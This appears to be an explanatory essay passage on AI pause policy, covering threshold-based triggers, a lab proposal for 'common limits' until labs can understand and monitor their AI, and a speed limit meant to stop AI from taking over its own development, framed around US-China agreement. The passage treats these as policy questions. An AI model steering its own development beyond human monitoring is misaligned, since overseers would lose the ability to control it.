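Even if governments aren't ready to limit AI now, they may be able to agree on what would make them reconsider. The insurance argument works best while each government can imagine itself on either side of the rule, as it could now. A pause needs such terms anyway. According to Anthropic's June report, a credible one must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides.

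*Before parity* proposes a rule of this kind. When a new model crossed a defined threshold above the current state of the art, its owner would give others time to strengthen their defences. The rule would bind the United States first, and China would promise the same restraint if one of its models moved ahead.

Laboratories have begun to discuss thresholds among themselves. Kaplan describes a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for "common limits" that each laboratory would not cross until it could better understand and monitor its AI. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its makers train it for particular tasks. Loss is easy to compare, but it does not reflect that later training, so a laboratory could improve its models substantially without reaching the limit. Kaplan argues that a full system would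 have to compensate for such weaknesses.

According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's November essay also asks for a speed limit to stop AI from completely taking over its own development. The United States could set this limit by law without China. If China adopted a matching limit, that would be the start of an agreement, and reaching the limit could require the two governments to meet within, say, two weeks.

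China could judge whether Washington was sincere by the threshold it chose. If Washington set the threshold just above the best American model, the United States would reach it first and have to stop and talk while still ahead. If Washington instead waited until its companies had passed a level before declaring it dangerous, only China would be held back.
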